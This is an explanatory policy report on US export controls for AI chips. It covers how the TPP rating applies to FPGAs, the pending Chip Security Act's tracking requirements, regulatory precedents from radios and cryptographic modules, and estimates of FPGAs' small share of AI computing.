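MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step of matrix multiplication. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size in bits of the operation's largest input. An exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip, and if the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest total counts. Counting multiplications and additions separately, a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. An H100's TPP is about 15,800.

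The second test, performance density, divides the TPP by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. It counts only logic made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in most chips since the mid-2010s. The bureau added this test so that buyers couldn't get round the controls by combining many smaller chips. The thresholds are:

| TPP | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|
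| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |

The bureau reviewed licence applications for China under a presumption of denial, but created an exception for some less powerful chips if the exporter notified it first. Chip designers can target the rules' numerical limits very precisely. Nvidia's H20 had a TPP of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. The government required licences for it anyway in April 2025.

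The text settles part of the commenter's question. A note to the control lists field-programmable logic devices, the regulators' term for FPGAs and similar chips, alongside GPUs. Under another note, exporters must use the highest MacTOPS theoretically possible and assume that this is the highest figure the manufacturer advertises. An FPGA therefore has a rating before anyone has designed a circuit for it. The communications half of the objection no longer applies because the new thresholds don't include the speed of data exchange, though the bureau said in one reply that it kept that measure.

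### Working the formula for one FPGA

Amazon's F2 servers use AMD's Virtex UltraScale+ VU47P chip. AMD's data sheets list 9,024 multiplier blocks, each able to multiply a 27-bit number by an 18-bit number, and a top speed of 891 million clock cycles a second in the fastest version. If every block completes one multiply-accumulate operation per cycle, the chip performs 9,024 × 891 million, or about 8.04 trillion, operations a second. The TPP is then 2 × 8.04 × 27, or about 434.

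The answer depends on what the exporter counts:

| Method | MacTOPS | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 27-bit multiplication per block | 8.04 | 27 | 434 |
| Two 8-bit multiplications per block | 16.08 | 8 | 257 |
| One per block, with the 48-bit running total as an input | 8.04 | 48 | 772 |

AMD's marketing figures for the family appear to use the second method, since engineers often fit two 8-bit multiplications into one block for AI work. The third method is a literal reading of the rule, because the number being added is also an input to the operation. None of these figures comes near 1,600, so the density test never applies.

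These counts leave out multipliers built from ordinary logic cells, which a buyer could also configure. Suppose one 8-bit multiply-accumulate unit takes 80 lookup tables and runs at 500 million cycles a second (illustrative figures, and probably optimistic if the whole chip is full). The VU47P's 1.3 million tables would then hold about 16,300 units and add roughly 130 to the TPP. An FPGA's theoretical maximum is hard to define because it depends on how efficiently someone could fill the fabric. The advertised maximum is much easier to find, which may be why the rule falls back on it.

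Chips that mix programmable fabric with fixed processors come closer to the threshold. AMD advertises 133 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the hard-wired "AI Engines" on its Versal VC1902. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so their TPP is 133 × 8, or 1,064. The chip's ordinary multiplier blocks would add about a tenth. Most of this rating comes from circuits that nobody can change after manufacture, so the commenter's objection hardly applies.

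A chip with a low TPP can still be subject to export controls. An older control, 3A001.a.7, covers FPGAs with more than 700 input and output pins of a certain type, or whose fast serial connections can together send at least 500 gigabits a second. The VU47P is well over the second limit. The commenter wanted to borrow this measure, among others. It suits a programmable chip better than TPP does, because the factory fixes the pins and the serial connections, but it is a weak indicator of AI performance.

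### What the rating ignores

Loading a different configuration can't change a chip's TPP, because the rating already assumes the fastest one. This helps regulators, because the rating stays valid without anyone having to inspect the circuit.

The same feature means that a limit in a configuration file gives the seller no relief from the controls. If a company sold an accelerator card with an FPGA rated above 4,800 and a configuration that held it to a tenth of its speed, the card would still, on a plain reading, count as a chip above 4,800, since the chip could theoretically do more. The bureau's 2023 rule did invite comments on technical measures that might exempt otherwise controlled chips, and the RAND report on offline licensing took its subtitle from that request. The bureau had created no such exemption by late 2026.

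The 3A090 rating also applies to one chip at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security said so in reply to another commenter, explaining that an older measure for computers instead adds up performance across chips. A thousand VU47Ps in one building would each be rated separately, at a TPP of 434.

3A090 also excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, unless their TPP reaches 4,800. This test works for gaming cards, which have their own market. But FPGA makers sell the same chip for telephone masts, medical scanners and servers. The buyer determines its use by configuring it, so an exporter has to judge the chip by its advertising.

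### Changes up to December 2026

The bureau has since changed who needs a licence much more than how exporters calculate the rating. In January 2025 it told chip factories to presume that advanced logic chips belong in the top tier unless the designer had approval or other evidence showed otherwise. One kind of evidence was a transistor count below 30 billion for the packaged chip. Transistor count is a poor measure of an FPGA's computing power, because an FPGA spends many of its transistors on wiring and configuration memory. AMD's VU19P has 35 billion transistors but only 3,840 multiplier blocks, and the first method above gives it a TPP of about 185. AMD was on the original list of approved designers, so the presumption didn't affect it, but a newcomer with a similar chip would have had to prove that the chip wasn't an AI accelerator.

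In January 2026 the bureau began to consider some sales to China case by case. Eligible chips needed a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, limits that Nvidia's H200 met.

The latest change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion, but excludes American companies that meet reporting conditions. The rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide controls that the government never enforced. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule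 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it also narrows the ways factories can overcome the presumption about advanced chips. None of these changes alters the TPP formula.

One exemption in the November rule does depend on what the chips are running. Commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, need no licence. An exporter can't use TPP to tell whether the exemption applies, because a chip's TPP is the same whether it recommends films or trains a language model. The exporter has to find out from the data centre and its customers what the chips are running.

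### The Chip Security Act

The controls described so far apply when a chip is sold, rented out or moved. The Chip Security Act would add a continuing duty for exporters to be able to tell whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden. Its supporters point to the scale of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025.

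The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Its supporters then looked for a larger bill to attach it to. The usual choice is the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the Senate's version would include the act and two other chip bills. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that Beijing condemned the plan on those grounds. The defence bill then ran into trouble unrelated to chips. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the war in Iran, and that the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July.

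Most of the obstacles were gone by December. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave it on 3 December. The act was not yet law on 9 December, but *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that day that the House's final version contained all three bills and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

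### What the act would require

These details come from Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which offered the act's text in June as an addition to the House defence bill. The December version may differ. The June text puts location first. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted it.

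The term covers more than technology in the chip. The department could accept any of the following:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from a US-based or otherwise reliable company that it still controls all its chips
- a signal between the chip and a trusted server, which shows roughly where the chip is
- another method that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

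The first two would work for both FPGAs and GPUs, since neither depends on what the chip has loaded. The third would run in software or firmware, and the text rules out requiring location checks that need physical hardware changes. The law would thus put its only on-chip measure in the layer that can change after sale. That may be good enough for detecting smugglers. The department could require companies to report failed checks and evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a location.

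In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, points out that the committee's March text called the audits "periodic", and that a customer who can predict an inspection date can move things before the inspectors arrive. The June text also calls them "periodic".

The March version required location checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version required them only to the extent that the duty matched recommendations the Commerce Department itself would write in the first 210 days. It also lets the department waive the requirements if they would place an undue burden on American competitiveness, provided that other conditions hold and Congress gets 30 days' notice.

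In a second stage, the department would study ways to stop people from tampering with chips or disabling them, first within two years of enactment and then annually for three years. It would estimate what each method costs, whether it slows the chip or creates new weaknesses, and how much an adversary would have to spend to defeat it at scale. Nobody has published an estimate of that spending for an AI accelerator. If the department found a stronger mechanism appropriate, it could require that mechanism within two more years. If enactment came in December 2026, the basic location duty would have to be in place by December 2027, but a tamper-resistance requirement based on the first study could arrive as late as December 2030.

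The bill that Senator Cotton introduced in 2025 would also have had the department study ways to confirm what a chip is computing (workload verification) and ways to alter illegally acquired chips. The June text does not mention either, but it keeps a general phrase about any other method of preventing unauthorised use, so the department could still study workload verification.

### No usage limit

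The June text does not cap, meter or slow a chip's computing. Under one clause, the section does not direct the department to require any mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). This addresses the backdoor objection that Nvidia and others have raised. But the clause does not ban the department from requiring such mechanisms, and another clause leaves the department's existing export powers unchanged. A future administration that wanted usage limits would need authority from outside this section.

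The act could still make them easier to introduce. It would authorize the department to record where each covered chip is and who uses it, which is close to the chip registry in Ansari's list. The department would also have to recommend whether chips with security mechanisms could be exported to more countries. If chipmakers gained customers by adding location checks, they might accept stronger mechanisms for the same reason.

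Few FPGAs would come under the act. It covers only chips that the maker designed or marketed for data centres and that either fall under 3A090 and related controls or are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to chips that do. The act would cover a VU47P, which has a TPP of 434, only if the department decided it was similar enough to a controlled chip.

Nvidia has moved to track its chips before the law requires it. Faisal reports that on 30 November the company announced that specialist cloud providers abroad will have to run its Fleet Intelligence program, which lets American officials audit where the chips are. At a Senate hearing a few days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

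### Radios with replaceable software

Regulators have long certified devices whose behaviour depends on software, such as radios. A transmitter that uses the wrong frequency or too much power can disrupt other people's equipment, so manufacturers must have radios tested before sale. A new file can change a software-defined radio's frequency, power and type of signal, much as it can change an FPGA's circuit.

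The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote rules for these radios in 2001. Before loading software that changed the approved frequencies, signal type or maximum power, a manufacturer had to submit new test results and wait for the FCC to accept them. The manufacturer also had to take steps to ensure that a radio would accept only approved software. The approval therefore covered a combination of hardware and software.

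The system was harder to enforce when owners could replace a device's software. Many Wi-Fi routers can run free replacement firmware, which hobbyists and researchers use to fix security flaws or add features. Some people had also altered wireless equipment in ways that interfered with weather radars near airports. In 2014 the FCC required makers of equipment for the 5 GHz band, which those radars share, to prevent outsiders from reprogramming a device to transmit beyond its certified limits. In guidance from March 2015, the FCC asked applicants to explain how their routers prevented the installation of third-party firmware, and named DD-WRT, a popular free package.

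Owners and researchers protested in large numbers, especially after the FCC proposed wider changes to its certification rules that summer. They objected that the cheapest way to lock the radio is to lock the whole router, which also stops owners from repairing it. In November 2015 the FCC's chief engineer, Julius Knapp, wrote that the agency had not meant to ban open-source firmware, and the agency removed the reference to DD-WRT from its guidance.

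Manufacturers still took different approaches after the clarification. TP-Link, a large router maker, began blocking third-party firmware on models for the American market, citing the FCC's rules. Linksys stored the radio's limits on its WRT routers separately, so that owners could replace the rest of the firmware. In August 2016 TP-Link settled with the FCC. It paid $200,000 because some of its routers had a country setting that let users exceed the approved power in the 2.4 GHz band, and it agreed to look for ways to allow third-party firmware on its 5 GHz routers.

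In that case, TP-Link's own firmware had offered the setting, so accepting only files signed by the manufacturer would not have prevented the breach. Such a rule also fails when a GPU vendor signs a flawed release, as Nvidia did with its mining limiter.

Linksys's arrangement resembles the proposal to keep a meter in an FPGA's static region and let the customer change the rest. It suits a radio because the regulator cares about a few settings that one part of the device controls, and the owner has little reason to change them. But on an FPGA accelerator, the customer replaces the part that does the arithmetic a usage limit is supposed to restrain. The static region can still meter data passing in and out of that part, or cut it off.

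The European Union wrote the idea of an approved combination into law more directly. Article 3(3)(i) of its Radio Equipment Directive, adopted in 2014, requires equipment to accept new software only after someone has demonstrated that the equipment and software comply together. It applies only to types of equipment that the European Commission selects in a further act. Free-software groups campaigned against the provision for much the same reasons as the router owners in the United States, and the directive's preamble warns against using such checks to shut out independent software. The Commission set up an expert group and consulted the public, but as of 2025 it had not selected any equipment, although it had activated neighbouring provisions on cybersecurity. The closest legal model for a rule that a chip may load only approved configurations had therefore gone more than ten years without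 taking effect.

### Certificates for cryptographic hardware

FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic hardware and software, allows for devices that change after certification. A laboratory tests a product, and the certificate lists the hardware and firmware versions tested. If the owner loads firmware that the validation programme hasn't approved, the device may still work well, but it is no longer the validated product. Under the standard, replacing the whole firmware image creates a new module, which needs its own validation.

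The device must also check that new firmware is authentic before running it. Passing that check doesn't keep the certificate valid, so a genuine update from the manufacturer can end the validated state.

US federal agencies must use validated cryptography. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the validation programme with a Canadian partner, treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unencrypted. Agencies therefore have a strong reason to keep the approved version, and their auditors can check the version number on the device against the certificate.

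When someone finds a flaw in the approved firmware, the repaired version needs its own validation, and reviews have often taken more than a year. In the meantime, an agency can run either the validated module with a known flaw or the repaired one without a certificate. NIST's programme responded by adding a faster route for changes that fix a published vulnerability. In 2025 FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, told providers that they could use patched versions of validated modules before the new certificates arrived.

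A certified usage limit would have the same problem. If a certificate named the exact firmware that contained the limit, every fix would need a new certificate, and in the meantime owners would run either the flawed limit or an uncertified one. FPGAs would have far more versions. A certificate that covered only the static region and its meter would change much less often.

FIPS certification also relies on owners wanting to keep their validated status. An agency that loaded the wrong firmware would lose that status and might fail an audit, but a smuggler with AI accelerators has no validated status to protect. A regulator could use remote attestation to detect that a chip was running something other than the certified file, but only if the chip's owner let it send reports.

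## How much AI computing do reprogrammable chips supply?

The weaknesses of usage limits on FPGAs matter only if much AI computing runs on FPGAs or could move to them. FPGAs now probably supply less than 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, and companies mostly use them to run trained models (inference), not to train new ones. The best-funded startup selling FPGA-based AI servers is also moving to a chip with fixed circuits.

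### An FPGA card beside a GPU

AMD's Alveo V80, a data-centre card with 10,848 multiplier blocks, has a list price of $9,495. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's A100, a GPU made with the same generation of manufacturing technology. Nvidia's current top GPU, Rubin, is several generations newer.

| | AMD V80 | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | 25 | 624 | 17,500 |
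| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 0.82 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Power (watts) | 190 | 300 | about 2,500, with the equipment around it |

The V80's figure of 25 trillion is low because He and colleagues calculated it at the clock speed their own circuit reached. The maker's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2022) lists a maximum of 157 trillion for the V80's chip series. Even at that maximum, Rubin is about 110 times faster at arithmetic, but it has only about 23 times the memory bandwidth.

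The power figures for Rubin and the V80 cover different equipment. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts per GPU, including processors and networking. The V80's 190 watts are for the card alone. Even so, Rubin does at least eight times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as the V80.

Some of AMD's adaptive chips can do more arithmetic than the V80 because they contain hard-wired AI Engines. The data sheet's highest figure is 228 trillion operations a second, and AMD's *AI Edge Series* lists up to 184 trillion for a newer family. Rubin is more than 75 times faster than either.

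### Why programmable circuits are slower and larger

On an FPGA, signals travel between lookup tables through wires and switches that the manufacturer laid out before the circuit was designed. *Pipeline Stage Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations* (2025) explains that this travel often takes longer than the work inside the tables. The designer of a fixed chip can choose the width, spacing and layer of each wire and put memory next to the logic that uses it.

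*Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025) summarises an older experiment in which researchers built identical circuits on an FPGA and as ASICs. Signals took three to four times as long on the FPGA, which also used at least five times the area and power. The chips in that experiment had 90-nanometre features, which are very large by today's standards, but recent clock speeds show a similar gap. The FPGA circuit from He and colleagues ran at 250 million cycles a second, against 1,065 million for the A100.

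The size penalty comes from the memory that makes the chip programmable. An AND gate in fixed silicon needs about six transistors. A six-input lookup table stores 64 bits at around six transistors each, which comes to nearly 400 transistors before counting the switches that connect the table to the rest of the chip. The table can hold a much more complicated function than AND, so the average penalty is smaller than in this example.

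An FPGA's multiplier blocks are fixed silicon and avoid most of the penalty, but data still has to travel to them through the programmable wiring. The V80 also devotes space to hard-wired Ethernet and encryption circuits, which are useful in network equipment but do little for a language model.

### Language models on FPGAs

FPGAs run language models much better than their arithmetic speed suggests. A model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the model's weights from memory. When the chip serves one user, reading the weights usually takes longer than multiplying them.

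*SwiftKV* (2026) reports running the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on an FPGA at 81.5 tokens a second. The weights were stored at about 4 bits each, or 3.5 gigabytes in total. The card reads 460 gigabytes a second, so it could read all the weights at most 131 times a second. The arithmetic was light, at 13.5 billion operations per token, or about 1.1 trillion a second.

Other recent measurements vary widely. *SymbolicLight V2* (Liu, 2026) ran a small model designed to let the chip skip much of the work. *SoloQ* (2026) used a small development board to run an 8-billion-weight diffusion model, which refines a whole passage over several steps.

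| Work | Model size (weights) | AMD device | Tokens a second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SoloQ* | 8 billion | ZCU104 board | 0.25 | 24 |
| *SwiftKV* | 7 billion | Alveo U55C | 81.5 | 0.41 |
| Liu | 194 million | Alveo U50C | 643 | 0.044 |

At *SoloQ*'s speed, a 100-word answer would take more than eight minutes. Liu's prototype used 89% less energy per token than an Nvidia RTX 5090. However, Liu cautions that the GPU was running at higher numerical precision and not in its most energy-efficient setting, and that the prototype's model was of lower quality than a conventional one trained on the same budget.

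He et al. found that an A100 running up-to-date software was 2 to 6.4 times faster than the best earlier FPGA designs, with similar or better energy efficiency. Their own FPGA design therefore replaces most multiplication with stored answers. The chip matches each pair of input numbers to the nearest of 64 standard pairs, matches the weights to one of 16, and looks up the product in a table. For example, it might treat the input (6, 3) as (6, 2). With weights (1, 3), the stored answer is then 12 instead of the exact 15.

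Retraining the model to tolerate these approximations lowered its score on a reading test from 72.8 to 69.7. The V80 ran Qwen 3, a model with 1.7 billion weights, 1.1 to 3.3 times as fast as the GPUs and produced 3 to 6.6 times as many tokens per joule. This advantage may not last as models grow. For a version with 32 billion weights, He and colleagues estimated that the V80 would be slower than an A100 using 4-bit weights. Their design uses a quarter of the usual arithmetic operations, so an operation count would be a poor measure of how much AI work it does.

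These comparisons generally involve one user or a few. A GPU has much more spare arithmetic capacity than an FPGA, and it can use that capacity by reading the weights once for many users' requests.

FPGAs can also work alongside GPUs. *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) ran the memory-heavy steps on an FPGA and the rest on a GPU, which cut energy use by factors of 1.07 to 4.66, depending on the task. A usage limit on the GPU would still restrict such a system.

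### Training

All of these results are for inference. He and colleagues trained their FPGA model on A100s, which took about ten GPU-hours. The large training runs whose hardware is public used GPUs or fixed-design accelerators such as Google's TPUs. Arora, the Arizona State engineer who argues for FPGAs on energy grounds, works mainly on inference, and the university's article about him says GPUs excel at training.

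FPGAs are weakest at floating-point arithmetic, which training usually needs. He et al. put the V80 FPGA's peak at 5.3 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations a second, and Nvidia puts Rubin's at 4,000 trillion. At those speeds, a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days would take about 290 Rubin GPUs or 218,000 V80s. The V80s would cost about $2 billion at list price. Real systems run well below their peak speeds, and linking 218,000 FPGAs would be a major engineering project.

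### Who sells FPGA-based AI systems

Microsoft was an early large user of reprogrammable chips for AI. Its Project Brainwave ran neural networks on Intel FPGAs for Bing search and the Azure cloud, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

The most prominent seller today is Positron, a startup in Reno, Nevada. eeNews Europe's *Positron raises $23.5m for FPGA-based sustainable AI* reported that Positron's Atlas server uses eight Altera Agilex 7 FPGAs. Positron shipped the first Atlas in August 2024 and says it had more than 50 racks at Oracle by August 2026. *Positron's Asimov puts memory first* (Peddie, 2026) confirms that Atlas runs in Oracle's cloud.

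Positron's performance claims are strong but hard to compare. Its *Software & Systems Overview* reports that Atlas generates 152 tokens a second per user on a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 with eight users at once, compared with 47 for an Nvidia server with H100s. Atlas used 1,800 watts and the Nvidia server 3,800, so Atlas delivered nearly seven times the performance per watt. In a 2024 endorsement on Intel's website, Positron's then chief executive claimed an advantage of only 3.5 times over leading GPUs, on a slightly different set of models. Eight users is also a light load for a server with H100s. Jon Peddie Research's *Positron jumps up to the big league investment circle* reports that the trading firm Jump, which has since invested in Positron, saw about a third of the delay of GPU systems.

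Positron plans to release each major design on FPGAs for early customers and then as a fixed chip, according to Jon Peddie Research. Asimov, the fixed successor to Atlas, is due in 2027. *Chipmaker Positron nabs $875M to speed up inference with consumer-grade memory* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $5 billion in September, five times its February valuation, and that the funding is meant to bring Asimov to production. Asimov will have ordinary processor cores for tasks its main circuits don't handle well, so for a regulator it would be much like a GPU, with a fixed circuit and replaceable software.

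ElastixAI is betting on reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) for generative AI. Its co-founder Mohammad Rastegari argues in DGT Industrial's *ElastixAI Emerges From Stealth With FPGA Approach to Gen AI Supercomputing* that a custom chip takes more than three years to reach production, while AI models can change substantially in months. He points to companies that had to redesign their chips when mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, became popular. Myrtle.ai sells Vollo, an inference product for Altera's FPGAs.

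Chinese FPGA makers include Anlogic, Gowin, Pango Microsystems and Fudan Microelectronics. Their chips have mostly been smaller than AMD's largest and made with older manufacturing processes. A Chinese buyer who wants a domestic AI chip would more likely choose Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which are designed for AI.

### What share FPGAs supply

The usual estimates of AI computing capacity don't list FPGAs. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* counts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei, plus AMD's Instinct GPUs, and says that together they account for the "large majority" of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds the Chinese company Cambricon. FPGAs are in the remainder, along with startups' chips and the custom chips of companies that Epoch doesn't track.

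Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips named in AI research papers. Nvidia accounts for about 91% of the mentions projected for 2026. The other 9% covers FPGAs, AMD's GPUs, and chips from Google, Apple, Huawei and the startups. This measure probably overstates FPGAs' share of AI computing, because designing circuits for them is an academic specialty that produces many papers but little computing.

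Sales figures give a rough upper limit on how much AI computing FPGAs supply. AMD's embedded division, which includes the former Xilinx, had revenue of about $3.6 billion in 2024, and Altera had about $1.5 billion. If all of that revenue had come from V80 cards at list price, the two companies would have sold about 540,000 cards that year. At the data sheet's maximum arithmetic speed, those cards would equal about 42,000 H100s, or 0.3% of the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch counted at the start of 2026. By memory bandwidth, they would equal about 130,000 H100s, still under 1%. Most of the two companies' real sales go to telecoms, industry, defence and other markets, so FPGAs' actual share of AI computing must be far smaller.

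### If FPGAs stay marginal

Given these figures, a regulator who wants to limit large training runs can reasonably focus on GPUs and other fixed accelerators. The regulator would still have to deal with weaknesses in vendor-signed firmware, but would not have to work out what customers' circuits do.

Under this reading, exempting FPGAs would have little downside. The main US control on AI chips already does not cover most of them. Even if the V80 performed 157 trillion 8-bit operations a second, its total processing performance (TPP) would be only about 1,260, below the control's lowest threshold.

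### If limits pushed buyers towards FPGAs

FPGAs' small share of AI computing could grow if usage limits made GPUs less attractive, but this is conjecture. The people who have written about buyers leaving restricted American GPUs, such as O'Grady and the CAIS Action Fund, expect those buyers to turn to Chinese suppliers and don't discuss FPGAs.

There is some indirect evidence that buyers will consider alternatives to GPUs. Deutscher reports that high-bandwidth memory, which server GPUs need, is in short supply, and Positron sells its next system partly on avoiding it. Positron's customers chose it for cost, power and availability, and a licence requirement on GPUs might give other buyers a further reason to switch. The cost of switching would depend on the workload. Replacing 1,000 H100s, which cost $30 million at $30,000 each, would take about 4,100 V80s to match their memory bandwidth,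 at a list price of $39 million. Matching their 8-bit arithmetic would take about 12,700 V80s and $121 million.

A company that only wanted to run a trained model for a few users at a time might find FPGAs a tolerable substitute, if it could find engineers to design the circuits, but a developer training a frontier model would not. Regulators could probably leave FPGAs out of limits on training for some years, but to restrict inference as well, they would have to track how many large FPGAs were going into data centres.
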